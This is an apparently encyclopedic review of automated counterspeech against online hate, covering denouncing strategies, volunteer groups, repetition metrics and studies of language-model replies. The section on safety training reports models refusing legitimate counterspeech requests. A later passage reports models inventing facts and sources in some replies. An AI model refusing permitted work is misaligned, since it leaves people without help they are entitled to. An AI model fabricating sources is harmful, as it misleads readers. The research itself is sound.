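# Automated counterspeech: templated denouncing and the use of human-written responses

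## Counterspeech and the reasons for automating it

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hateful speech, or supports the people it targets, without removing the speech. It needs no action from the platform or the police, and it leaves everyone free to keep talking. In a 1927 opinion, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, where there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". American lawyers often call this principle the counterspeech doctrine. Wright, Ruths and colleagues (2017) remark in *Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* that the idea had become widely accepted without any data to support it. Since about 2019, computer scientists have been trying to produce counterspeech automatically, with programs that learn to write from large amounts of text.

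Keller and Askanius (2020) call hate speech a highly contested term in *Combatting hate and trolling with love and reason*, but most definitions centre on hostility towards people because of the group they belong to.

A counter-narrative is counterspeech that answers the claim in a hateful post with facts, arguments or another point of view. Activists often use the word differently. The Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit team that studies speech likely to lead to violence between groups, uses "counterspeech" for direct responses and "counternarrative" for a contrary view that doesn't respond to a particular post. *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech*, from The Future of Free Speech, explains that a feminist essay is a counternarrative to misogyny in this sense. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024),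 a review of 100 papers from computing and the social sciences, reports that computer scientists have mostly ignored the distinction. The first definition is the useful one for automated replies, because any text a program posts under a comment is a direct response, whether or not it addresses what the comment claimed.

### Eight strategies

Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project and her colleagues studied replies on Twitter between 2014 and 2016 and sorted them into eight strategies. Most later work starts from their list and makes small changes, such as adding the counter-question. Chung and colleagues illustrate most of the strategies with invented replies to one invented post, "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources". The table shortens or rewords most of their examples. The last row describes a real image that Twitter users spread in 2015 in response to an anti-Muslim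 hashtag.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | Studies find that migrants, taken together, pay in more than they receive. |
| Hypocrisy | That's rich, given what the British Empire took from its colonies. |
| Warning of consequences | Posting this is illegal, and the police may call on you. |
| Affiliation | I'm British too and life is hard, but immigrants aren't why you're out of work. |
| Denouncing | Stop with the racist and derogatory slurs. It's unacceptable to talk this way. |
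| Humour | Think how the Spanish feel when you turn up on the Costa del Sol. |
| Tone (here, positive) | Immigrants bring skills and ideas, and the health service couldn't run without them. |
| Images | A nun in a habit next to a Muslim woman in a hijab. |

Denouncing means expressing disapproval of a post without answering its claims. The example in the table illustrates this well, perhaps unintentionally, because someone could paste it under an insult to any group. It would fit some of those insults better than the post about immigrants that it answers, which contains no slurs. The warning about the police could be reused almost as widely. The other written replies would make no sense under a post about, say, women drivers.

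It is unclear whether presenting facts works better than denouncing. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a practical guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues that came out of the same research, recommends labelling a post as racist or hateful, because the label shames people who do not think of themselves as racists. The guide discourages fact-checking, along with insults and harassment, because people with entrenched views tend to fit a new fact to the conclusion they already hold or look for other evidence to support it. It acknowledges that a correction may help an uninformed audience, but says this is hard to prove.

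The guide's cases also don't fit neatly under its headings. Its example of labelling is a man who complained in 2013 that an Arab had won Miss America. Other users called him a racist and told him that the winner, Nina Davuluri, was not an Arab. He apologised two days later. Because the denunciation and the correction arrived together, nobody can tell which led him to apologise. The researchers also looked specifically for successes. Wright and colleagues, who belong to the same team, describe searching for "golden conversations", in which a hateful post met a reply and then an apology, a retraction or a deletion. Most of the cases they report came from news stories and other literature. Such a collection can show that a strategy sometimes works, but not how often the same reply failed.

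### Three audiences

A public reply has up to three kinds of reader, and they want different things from it.

Counterspeech is most obviously aimed at the person who wrote the post, whom the counterspeaker may hope to persuade or only to stop. The best-known convert is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American church notorious for its hatred of gay people, and ran a Twitter account to spread its message. Over a long period, strangers on Twitter argued with her but also talked to her about music and food, and she credits her growing sense of community with them for her eventual departure from the church. They wrote their replies to her, whereas someone who receives the same line as thousands of others has no such relationship to respond to.

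The case for denouncing is strongest when the audience is the people under attack, who may not need an argument. Chung and colleagues say a reply should show targets that they are not alone and that many people do not share the poster's attitudes. A plain "this is unacceptable" from a stranger could help an immigrant reading the invented post above more than a paragraph on public finances.

Most counterspeakers write for bystanders, meaning everyone else who reads the thread. In *Combating Hate Speech Through Counterspeech* (2019), published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Cathy Buerger, an anthropologist at the Dangerous Speech Project, discusses her interviews with about 40 people who answer hatred online. Most said they mainly wanted to reach the wider readership or improve the discussion, rather than convert the author. Activists hope to reach the "movable middle", people who follow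 an argument without a firm opinion of their own. Giving reasons can help these readers decide. Other bystanders already agree with the counterspeaker but have kept quiet, and for them it may be enough to see somebody speak up.

Research has not followed these priorities closely. Benesch and colleagues concentrated on effects on the author because they are easier to study, but said that effects on the audience may well be larger and more common. Researchers can see an apology or a deleted post, but they have no record of a bystander who reads a reply, reconsiders a prejudice and scrolls on.

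### Answering by hand: the #iamhere groups

The largest organised effort of this kind began in Sweden in 2016, when the journalist Mina Dennert noticed a surge of xenophobia online and asked friends to help her answer it. The group took the name #jagärhär, "I am here". Administrators post links in the group to news articles on Facebook that have drawn hateful comments. Members then write replies under the articles and add the hashtag so that other members can find and like them. Facebook ranks comments partly by likes and answers, so the group's comments rise and the hateful ones sink to where few people will read them.

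The members write their own texts, but they must keep a respectful tone, avoid condescension and not spread rumours or prejudice. When readers responded to a report of plague in China with comments about a "contagious country" and Chinese diets, members used both counter-narrative and denouncing. They corrected the errors about plague, disputed the idea that Chinese diets are uniquely dangerous and called many of the comments racist. In her ethnographic study of the group, *#iamhere*, Buerger argues that members fight the effects of hateful speech but do little to prevent more of it. They hide hateful comments, speak to the movable middle and encourage others to join in.

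By August 2019, the Swedish group had about 74,000 members, and activists in 13 other countries had copied it. The German group, #ichbinhier, had more than 45,000 members and 37 moderators that November, according to the Initiative kulturelle Integration's *Projekt der Woche* (2019). The whole network later had over 150,000 members in 17 countries, according to The Future of Free Speech.

Even so, there is far more hate speech than volunteers can answer. In a 2018 survey that Keller and Askanius cite, 78 per cent of German internet users had come across hate speech online, as had 96 per cent of those aged 14 to 24. According to a University of Münster flyer, one German reporting office, REspect! im Netz, received nearly 22,000 reports of hate speech in 2025, and many victims never report what happens to them. It is harder to say whether the total is growing. Buerger's instinct in 2019 was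 that there is no more hate in the world than before and that social media makes it easier to see, but volunteers have to answer what is visible in either case.

The work also wears people down. Susanne Tannert, a member of #ichbinhier who reads hateful comments for several hours a day, told EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, that many members become exhausted and discouraged. Most of Buerger's interviewees called the work lonely, and people who answer hateful comments often become targets themselves. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that Dennert regularly received death threats and that someone had once sent bullets to her father. Members told Buerger that working in a group made them braver and better able to keep going.

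Chung and colleagues argue for automating counterspeech on the grounds that good counterspeech takes time and considerable expertise to write, and that a program that does part of the writing could spare practitioners some of their exposure to harmful material. How much it spares them depends on who does the rest of the work. A volunteer who reads each post, checks a machine's draft and sends it under her own name saves typing time, but she still reads the post, and its author can still threaten her.

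### Three ways to produce a reply

The simplest automatic reply is a fixed message that someone writes once and a program posts whenever it detects a certain word or kind of post. Chung and colleagues quote one that Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) tried in an experiment with replies to verbal aggression: "Let's try to express our points without hurtful language." People also send fixed messages by hand. Dawud Walid, an African-American Muslim, searched Twitter for an Arabic word meaning "slave" that some users applied to black people, and sent each of them the same article he had written against it. Wright and colleagues report that some apologized and promised to stop, while one replied with a tweet that repeated the word as often as the length limit allowed. Walid's message had substance because it addressed the specific word he was searching for, but it would have been useless against other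 kinds of abuse.

A program can also fill in a template, such as "Please don't talk about ___ like that", with the name of the group mentioned in the post. The result looks a little more like an answer, but the program uses only that name and ignores what was written about the group.

The third way is to generate a new text for each post. The program then has the whole post to work from, but it may not use it. For the purpose of judging replies, a template is any reply or pattern of wording that would fit many different posts equally well, so a newly generated sentence can be a template just as a stored one can. Templates lack specificity, which is how closely a reply addresses the post it answers.

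### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) Suppose the text so far is the post about immigrants followed by the opening of a reply, "Immigrants do not". The model might give "steal" a probability of 20 per cent and "take" 15 per cent, with the rest spread thinly over tens of thousands of other words. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

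P(reply | post) = P(word 1 | post) × P(word 2 | post, word 1) × P(word 3 | post, words 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The post comes after the bar in every factor, so it can influence each word, and a reply can be specific to the post only through this influence. If replacing one post with another barely changes the probabilities, the model will write much the same replies to both.

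The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next word in a vast amount of text, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text fluently. There are two common ways to make it produce counterspeech.

Prompting means giving the model an instruction without changing its parameters. The user writes something like "Reply politely to this post and correct its main error", adds the post, and the model generates a reply. Fine-tuning means training the model further on hateful posts paired with the kind of reply the researcher wants, which shifts its parameters towards producing similar replies. Many early counterspeech generators were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which followed instructions poorly. Current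 chat models produce a fluent reply from a prompt alone, so fine-tuning is now optional, though it used to be nearly necessary.

Both methods need a rule for turning probabilities into text, which is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, so the same model always gives the same reply to the same post. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling picks the next word at random according to the probabilities, so "steal" in the example above would come up about one time in five, and a second run on the same post could produce a different reply. The choice of decoding rule strongly affects how repetitive the output is.

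Using text written by people does not always prevent generic replies, because people write them too. In the collections that people have written for training generators, Chung and colleagues found short, generic responses to be common, and they quote one that would fit almost any insult to Muslims: "How can you say that about a faith of 1.6 billion people?" Wright and colleagues give some reason to expect more variety from human writers. They saw no sign of templates in the counterspeech they reviewed, and they expected any two examples to differ in language, syntax and style, but they had picked out striking exchanges. These findings raise the questions of what a reply loses when it could have been sent to anyone, and whether text written by people can supply it.

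## How repetitive replies arise and how to measure them

Researchers attribute generic replies to four causes: prewritten messages, training and decoding that favour the likeliest reply, safety training that makes a model refuse to reply or avoid the post's claims, and vague prompts. The first needs no experiment to confirm, because a prewritten message is the same every time. Baer, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) criticise existing methods for either needing human intervention or failing to adapt to the post. Language models were meant to fix this, but Bonaldi (2025) compared several in *Machines Against Rage* and called it a major weakness that they tend to write vague replies that "can technically work with any input". The other three causes are proposed explanations for this vagueness, and the evidence for them is uneven.

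### Why the likeliest reply is a stock one

Suppose 30 per cent of the people who answer any hateful post write the same stock sentence, "This language is not acceptable". The other 70 per cent answer the post's claims and split evenly among seven specific answers, with 10 per cent giving each one. Under the next post, the seven answers are different but the stock sentence is the same.

A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.3 and each specific answer 0.1. A decoding rule that picks the most likely reply will therefore return the stock sentence under this post and every other, even though most people in the training data wrote something specific.

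Sampling at random would preserve the human proportions, but developers usually adjust it to avoid strange output. One common adjustment is temperature, a number T that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares every probability, which gives 0.09 for the stock sentence and 0.01 for each of the seven others. The stock sentence's share rises to 0.09/0.16, or 56 per cent. Another adjustment, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most likely options. With k = 3, only two specific answers remain alongside the stock sentence, which comes up 60 per cent of the time.

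The example is simplified, because real models choose words and not whole replies. If all seven specific answers began with "Immigrants", greedy decoding would start with that word, which has a probability of 0.7 against 0.3 for the start of the stock sentence, and would end up with a specific answer. Beam search, which compares longer sequences of words, would be more likely to produce the stock sentence. The size of the effect therefore depends on the data and the decoding rule. But a general denunciation always has the advantage that people can write it under any post, while each specific answer fits only a few.

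In the example, all the repetition comes from decoding and none from training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the view that ordinary training does not cause repetition. Its experiments show that a model's output can be either less or more varied than the human text it should resemble, and that further fine-tuning brings it closer to that text in both cases. However, research that the same paper reviews has shown that variety falls with preference optimisation, the later stage of training in which developers push a chat model towards replies that raters like. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that current models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts of all kinds, and that different models give similar replies.

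Decoding cannot fully explain repetitive counterspeech. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) had three models answer posts that spread conspiracy theories. They ran two of them, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely words, which samples directly from the models' own probabilities. The replies were still often generic and repetitive, so the stock phrases must already have been probable without any help from decoding. Preference optimisation may well have made them probable, but that is a guess until somebody compares one model's counterspeech before and after that stage.

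### Counting repeated words

Most measures of repetition count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Take three replies:

- This language is not acceptable.
- This language is not okay.
- This language is hurtful.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number, so a higher score means more variety. The three replies contain 14 words, of which 7 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.50. They contain 11 two-word runs, of which 6 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.55.

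A higher repetition rate, by contrast, means more repetition. The rate is the share of the different n-grams that occur more than once, averaged over several values of n. Of the six different two-word runs above, three occur more than once ("this language", "language is" and "is not"), so the share for n = 2 is one half. Both measures depend on the amount of text, because ordinary runs such as "of the" recur more often as a text gets longer. Comparing 100 long replies with 100 short ones will therefore make the long ones look more repetitive than they are.

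Diversity is how much the replies in a set differ from one another, and the usual calculation compares them in pairs:

diversity = 1 − (mean similarity over all pairs of replies)

One simple measure of similarity is word overlap. The F1 score for two replies is twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. The first two replies above have five words each and share four, so their score is 8/10, or 0.80. The third reply has four words and shares three with each of the others, so both of those pairs score 6/9, or 0.67. The mean of the three scores is 0.71, so the diversity is about 0.29.

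Many researchers compare replies by meaning instead of word overlap, using a model that turns each reply into a list of numbers. This choice changes the scores considerably, so a diversity score of 0.7 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.7 in another.

None of these measures takes the post into account. "Hatred has no place here" and "Please stop insulting people" share no words, so word overlap gives them a perfect diversity score of 1, yet either would fit under almost any hateful comment. A generator tuned for diversity alone might produce generic denunciations in varied wording. Good replies can also score badly. If ten posts claim that immigrants pay no tax, ten proper corrections will all contain "immigrants", "pay" and "tax", which lowers their diversity score.

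A comparison of small models shows how widely diversity and specificity can diverge. Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model an instruction and one example reply, then asked 54 people recruited online to sort its output into five classes, from gibberish to "relevant and specific". The table compares the results for two of those classes with the diversity scores from the same one-example setting.

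| Model | Diversity | Relevant but generic | Relevant and specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 0.78 | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.73 | 43.0% | 37.8% |
| SmolLM 360M | 0.72 | 27.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 14.8% | 81.1% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 0.66 | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.64 | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The three most diverse models are also the three least specific. The smallest one ranks first for diversity partly because it produces nonsense. Raters judged 32 per cent of its replies to be gibberish or irrelevant, and another 33 per cent to be relevant but flawed. The raters agreed only weakly, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but their disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap between 81 and 9 per cent.

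### Rating specificity

Specificity depends on both the reply and the post, so someone has to read both to judge it, usually with a rating scale. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from 1 to 5. A reply scores 1 if it is generic and ignores the content of the post, 2 if it touches only the general theme, 3 if it mixes some particulars with general statements, 4 if it engages directly with specific points, and 5 if it counters the post precisely. Two trained raters agreed closely on these scores.

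A scale like this relies on raters to imagine other posts that a reply might fit. A swap check would avoid this by showing half the raters the reply under its own post and half under a different one, without telling them which they had. All the raters would score how well the reply fits the post they saw. "Immigrants pay more in tax than they take out" might score 4.5 under its own post about welfare and 1.5 under a post about crime, while "Everyone deserves respect" might score 3.5 under both. The drop in score when the reply is moved to a different post measures how much it depends on what it answers.

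The test is fairer if the second post makes a different claim about the same group. If the second post attacks a different group, any reply that merely names the first group will look specific. Keeping the group the same would also catch a fill-in template such as "Please don't talk about immigrants like that," which fits both posts equally well.

### Llama 2 against Reddit users and crowd workers

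Song and colleagues studied whether people and programs can tell machine-written counterspeech from human counterspeech, and what distinguishes the two. They collected 14,973 human replies from Reddit, where users had answered hateful posts unprompted, and counted a reply as counterspeech only if three separate classifiers agreed that it was. Another 14,208 human replies came from an earlier dataset written by crowd workers, who are paid per item on an online platform to write or rate text.

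For the machine side they used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and produced replies in four ways:

- **Prompting.** The model received the post and the request "Please write a counterspeech to the Reddit hate comment", along with an instruction to write in Reddit style.
- **Prompting and selecting.** The model wrote ten replies to each post, and a program chose among them for diversity and relevance.
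- **Fine-tuning.** The training replies came mostly from crowd workers or experts.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They started from a fine-tuned model and rewarded it for replies that a classifier expected to lead to less uncivil conversations.

The researchers then trained a classifier to separate machine replies from human ones, and asked two doctoral students to do the same by eye with 100 replies from each source. The table gives the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of replies labeled machine-written that were) and recall (the share of machine-written replies that were labeled as such). A score of 1 means no mistakes, and guessing gives about 0.5.

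| Source | Classifier F1 | Human F1 | Specificity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.99 | 0.96 | around 3 |
| Prompting and selecting | 0.99 | 0.96 | around 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.55 | mostly 3 to 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.94 | median 1.5 |
| Crowd workers | – | – | median 2.5 |
| Reddit users | – | – | 1 to 5, often 4 or 5 |

Replies from three of the four methods were easy to spot, partly because they used stock phrases. Prompted replies kept repeating "It's understandable that" and the idea that we can build a better society by working together. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "I encourage you to strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people". Some machine replies also lectured the poster on the literal meaning of a single insulting word and missed what the poster had meant by it. The difference in politeness was slight by comparison.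 On a scale from 0 to 7, a second classifier scored the machine replies at 2.37 and the human ones at 2.14.

With the fine-tuned replies, the human raters did little better than chance at telling machine text from human text, yet they agreed with each other on 94 per cent of their verdicts. They apparently shared a clear idea of what machine text looks like, but it was wrong for these replies. Song and colleagues traced some of the errors to formulaic sentences written by crowd workers, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", which the raters mistook for machine text.

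This makes the success of fine-tuning harder to interpret. Nearly half of the human replies came from the crowd workers' dataset, which also supplied some of the training material. Of the models fine-tuned on a single collection, the one trained on the crowd workers' replies to Reddit posts was the hardest for the classifier to detect, with an F1 of 0.87. Song and colleagues conclude that it had picked up the style of Reddit. It may also have picked up the crowd workers' templates, in which case its replies were harder to detect partly because they were generic in the same way as the paid workers' replies.

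The paper's summary, that machine replies are less specific than human ones, is true only when the comparison is with Reddit users, who had chosen to answer a particular post and presumably had something to say about it. The crowd workers' median specificity score of 2.5 is below the score of Llama 2 with a plain prompt.

The model trained by reinforcement learning scored lowest, which suggests one way training could produce templates. A bland reply gives the other side little to be angry about, so rewarding civil conversations could easily end up rewarding blandness. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the model first learned from crowd workers' replies and may already have been using templates before reinforcement learning began.

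### The same gap under news articles

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, made a similar comparison with offensive Twitter comments about news articles. They collected 853 comments with other users' counterspeech replies, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to answer the same comments without further guidance. The human replies had a diversity of 0.90, while the models' replies scored between 0.58 and 0.66.

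The paper also gives diversity scores for the crowd workers' dataset that Song and colleagues used. Replies to posts on the social network Gab scored 0.73, and replies to posts on Reddit scored 0.72. The comparison is rough because the posts are different, but the paid writers' scores are again closer to the models' scores than to those of people who replied because they wanted to.

Lin and colleagues describe the replies from the plainly prompted models as almost all the same. One example begins "Let's remember that everyone deserves respect and understanding, regardless of gender", and another asks the poster to keep the conversation "respectful and productive". The model replies were politer than the human ones: 20.2 per cent had a positive tone, against 12.9 per cent of the human replies, and 6.9 per cent contained hostile language, against 16.0 per cent. Open denouncing was only slightly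 more common in the model replies. They were also longer, averaging 46 words against 19. Lin and colleagues report that the model replies lack novelty too, but they give no novelty score for the human replies, so the evidence that the models are more repetitive than people comes from the comparison of diversity.

Lin and colleagues asked raters to imagine that they had written the offensive comment and to say which of two replies would convince them better, and 77.4 per cent chose the model's. The test compares two replies to one comment, so it cannot detect that the model gives everybody the same answer, which a regular reader of the comment section would notice.

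### Safety training

Safety training could make counterspeech generic by leading the model to refuse to write anything or to write a reply that avoids addressing what the post claims.

The mechanism behind refusals is fairly well understood in outline. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate every cue in those requests with refusal, including harmless ones, and later refuses innocent requests that contain them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training made small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models much better at refusing harmful prompts, but that they also refused more than 20 per cent of prompts that only looked toxic. The two kinds of prompt are similar enough that training on one changes the response to the other.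 A request for counterspeech has to include the hateful post, so it is an obvious candidate for this mistake. The explanation is still incomplete, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing remedies for revealing little about why models trained on correct safety labels refuse harmless queries.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In tests by Muhammad and colleagues, Llama 3.2 refused to write counterspeech 10.1 per cent of the time in its 1-billion-parameter version and 4.5 per cent in its 3-billion version, with replies such as "I cannot generate harmful content". The other four models hardly ever refused. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a newer model released by OpenAI in 2025, refused 22.16 per cent of the items in a hate-detection test. GPT-5 only had to classify those items, so its refusal rate for writing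 counterspeech may differ.

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that refusals explain why the two Llama models had the lowest average diversity of the six. This is doubtful for the larger model, the 3-billion version. The gap was widest when the prompt contained no example, where it scored 0.51 and Gemma 2 scored 0.64. Even if all its refusals fell in that setting, one of the four tested, they would make up about 18 per cent of its replies there, and only about 3 per cent of pairs (0.18 × 0.18) would consist of two refusals. On a pairwise measure, identical refusals could therefore lower diversity by no more than about 0.03. The rest of the 0.13 gap has to come from replies in which the model did answer.

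Evaluations can also omit refusals. Song and colleagues left them out of their comparison, so their scores for Llama 2 cover only the posts it answered. An evaluation meant to show how a generator will behave in use should report the refusal rate alongside the quality of the replies.

The second effect is harder to catch, because the model does produce a reply. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested it with the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, from 2023, which they chose because as far as they knew it had no safety training. They took 227 posts from a white supremacist forum, each with at least one premise and a conclusion, and had the model answer them with and without a short safety instruction before the prompt. The instruction told the model to reply with care, respect and truth and to avoid harmful or negative content, and ended "Ensure replies promote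 fairness and positivity".

One of the posts claimed that no amount of aid could civilise Black people. With the safety instruction, the model replied that the statement was "harmful and unethical" and promoted a dangerous misconception, then called for a more just and equitable society. Without the instruction, the reply began, "The argument that black people are uncivilized is not supported by scientific evidence", and went on to say what civilisation does depend on. The first reply is mostly denouncing, and much of it would fit any racist post, while the second is a counter-narrative, though not a very good one.

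Seventeen graduate-level volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 for cogency, meaning the amount and logical soundness of the supporting arguments. The replies averaged 3.38 without the safety instruction and 3.04 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Those produced without the instruction were not noticeably ruder.

The evidence that the safety instruction made the replies more repetitive is much weaker. The repetition rate was 6.92 with the instruction and 6.81 without it, which is practically no difference. Bonaldi and colleagues also counted phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to", and found 58.6 per cent of them in the replies written with the instruction. The other 41.4 per cent appeared without it, in replies from a model with no known safety training, so Mistral had learned these phrases from something other than the instruction.

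The experiment also tested an instruction, not safety training. An instruction that demands positivity will produce positive sentiments, and a safety-trained model might behave differently. Bonaldi and colleagues say they used a single model so they could change one thing at a time. Their result shows that a guardrail can weaken the argument in a reply, but the stronger claim that safety training is what makes chat models denounce remains a conjecture.

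### Vague prompts

A prompt that contains only a post and the words "write counterspeech" doesn't specify what to answer, so a general denunciation satisfies it. More guidance improved the replies in the Mistral experiment, where those that attacked the hateful part of the argument scored 3.98 for relevance, against 3.50 when the prompt left the target open. Guidance also offset much of the loss in cogency caused by the safety instruction. The instruction cut cogency from 3.53 to 2.78 with an open prompt, but only from 3.48 to 3.27 when the prompt told the model to attack the stereotype behind the post.

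The replies to the stereotype got the best cogency score of all the strategies but also the worst repetition rate, 8.46. Bonaldi and colleagues explain that each volunteer saw only a few replies, produced with different strategies, and so didn't see the repetition. A prompt that directs the model to the same part of every post can make the replies both more relevant and more alike.

Including examples in the prompt can make replies more varied. When Lin and colleagues named a strategy in the prompt and added five human replies, the diversity of GPT-4's output rose from 0.62 to 0.78. They tested the two changes separately with GPT-3.5. Naming a strategy raised the score from 0.66 to 0.67, and adding three examples raised it to 0.78, so nearly all of the gain came from the examples. Llama 3's score fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

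Background information has a less certain effect. *Beyond Generic Responses* (Chang, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) reports that information about the targeted group makes replies more relevant, even with Llama 3. When Lin and colleagues added the headline of the news article, diversity rose by at most 0.05. They present one of the resulting replies as a sign of progress, but it tells a commenter who had accused a president's family of corruption that "we are all Americans at the end of the day". That reply would fit any American political quarrel, even though the model had the headline and the accusation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tests 36 combinations of extra context and fine-tuning. A few light combinations, which supplied the earlier conversation and the user's past comments, improved the ratings,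 but several others made the replies worse.

Detailed prompts can also produce generic replies. Lisker and colleagues wrote a step-by-step prompt around four strategies from psychological research: correcting facts, offering another explanation, telling a story and encouraging critical thinking. They used it with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to reply to 152 posts on X. The models mostly avoided storytelling and fell back on superficial statements. About 10 per cent of the replies contained invented facts, sources or figures, which were often hard to spot. Asking for specifics to make replies less vague may therefore lead a model to invent them when it has none. The posts promoted conspiracy theories, and only 17 of the 152 contained hate speech, so the results may not fully apply to counterspeech against hate.

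### Newer models

Complaints about repetition go back to ChatGPT, the first widely used chat model. *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng et al., 2023) found ChatGPT the most consistently good of the generators it compared, though "occasionally unspecific and repetitive". Tests since then have lagged behind model releases. Cima and colleagues used Llama 2 in a paper published in July 2026, and Muhammad and colleagues ran their human evaluation in January 2026 on models from 2024. *ParsCN* (2026) compared human-written Persian counter-narratives with ones from GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. The human texts got the highest average on every scale, with GPT-4o and Claude close behind. But the scales covered qualities such as relevance, tone and fluency, and a reply can score well on all of those and still be generic enough to fit many other posts.

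The low diversity scores of GPT-4 and Llama 3 are therefore weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 would write. Size and training matter, since Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters got more than twice as many "relevant and specific" ratings as the 1-billion version. But *Artificial Hivemind* still found strong repetition in 2025 models, on prompts unrelated to hate. A current model may draw on far more information about immigration and tax than Llama 2 did and still open every reply with the same appeal to respect.

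## Whether denouncing is easier to dismiss than a specific answer

The main objection to general denouncing is that anyone can easily dismiss it. Suppose a man posts that immigrants are stealing our resources, and a program replies, "This language is not acceptable." The reply doesn't address what immigrants take or contribute, so it neither rebuts his claim nor gives him an argument to answer. He can only dispute the replier's right to object, which he can do easily by saying that he is entitled to his opinion or asking who put the replier in charge. Readers who have seen the same sentence under other posts know that it does not depend on what he wrote, and they can mock it or scroll past.

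Stock wording also stands out because few people write that way unprompted. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Fine-Grained Taxonomy of Replies to Hate Speech*, report that phrases such as "... are inappropriate" and "... should be avoided" made up 5.6 per cent of the replies in a dataset written by paid workers. They found no such generic language in their own collection of 3,654 Reddit replies. Stock phrases can also reveal that a machine wrote a reply, as they did with Llama 2's prompted replies.

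Two Twitter exchanges quoted in *Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies* (Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco, 2023) show what the difference might look like. In one, a user admitted to disliking white people, and someone thanked the user for being honest and pointed out that this was racist. The reply was that racism means something else, followed by swearing, which turned the argument to the meaning of a word. In the other, a user wished death on an entire ethnic group, and someone objected that not all of them took part in the behaviour in question and that white people abuse animals too. The next reply was that the people in one particular country were horrible, which is still hostile but a narrower claim than the original. Two examples can't show how common either outcome is.

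### Why stereotypes survive disapproval

Disapproval is especially weak against stereotypes because they are usually generics, general statements that don't specify how many members of a group they cover. A single profound woman refutes "all women are shallow", and a survey could refute "most women are shallow". Neither would refute "women are shallow", because generics tolerate exceptions. For example, "dogs bite" is true even though most dogs never bite anyone.

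Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, draw on research in psychology and philosophy to explain why such beliefs are hard to shift. People accept a generic claim about a group on fairly weak evidence. If they don't know the group well, they tend to read the claim as covering nearly all its members. They associate a quality with the group particularly strongly if it is striking and negative. Someone can therefore form a belief from a handful of cases and apply it to millions of people. Replying "That's a hurtful thing to say" doesn't interrupt either step, because a hurtful statement can still be true.

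Many posts imply a stereotype without stating it. "Even a woman could fix that" takes for granted that women are bad at repairs. Maxime Lepoutre's *Hate Speech in Public Discourse* (2017) discusses Rae Langton's argument that listeners accept such assumptions as part of the conversation unless somebody explicitly challenges them. Calling the remark offensive may not be enough if the reply doesn't identify the assumption.

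More specific answers can also be dismissed, because the author of a post can accept a counterexample and call it an exception. Some authors do this in advance. One Reddit user quoted by Mun and colleagues wrote that gay men are incapable of committed relationships, conceded some exceptions, and put the share who preferred casual relationships at 98 per cent.

### Six ways to answer a stereotype

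Mun and colleagues break a stereotype into a group ("women"), a linking verb ("are") and a quality ("shallow"). They define six strategies, five of which try to weaken the connection between the group and the quality. The table gives one shortened reply for each strategy, all to the same stereotype.

| Strategy | What it does | Reply to "women are shallow" |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate groups | Points out that a comparable group has the quality too | Many men can be shallow as well. |
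| Alternate qualities | Gives the group a different, relevant quality | Many women are intelligent and profound. |
| Counterexamples | Names individuals or a precise subgroup that do not fit | Think of women philosophers, scientists and writers. |
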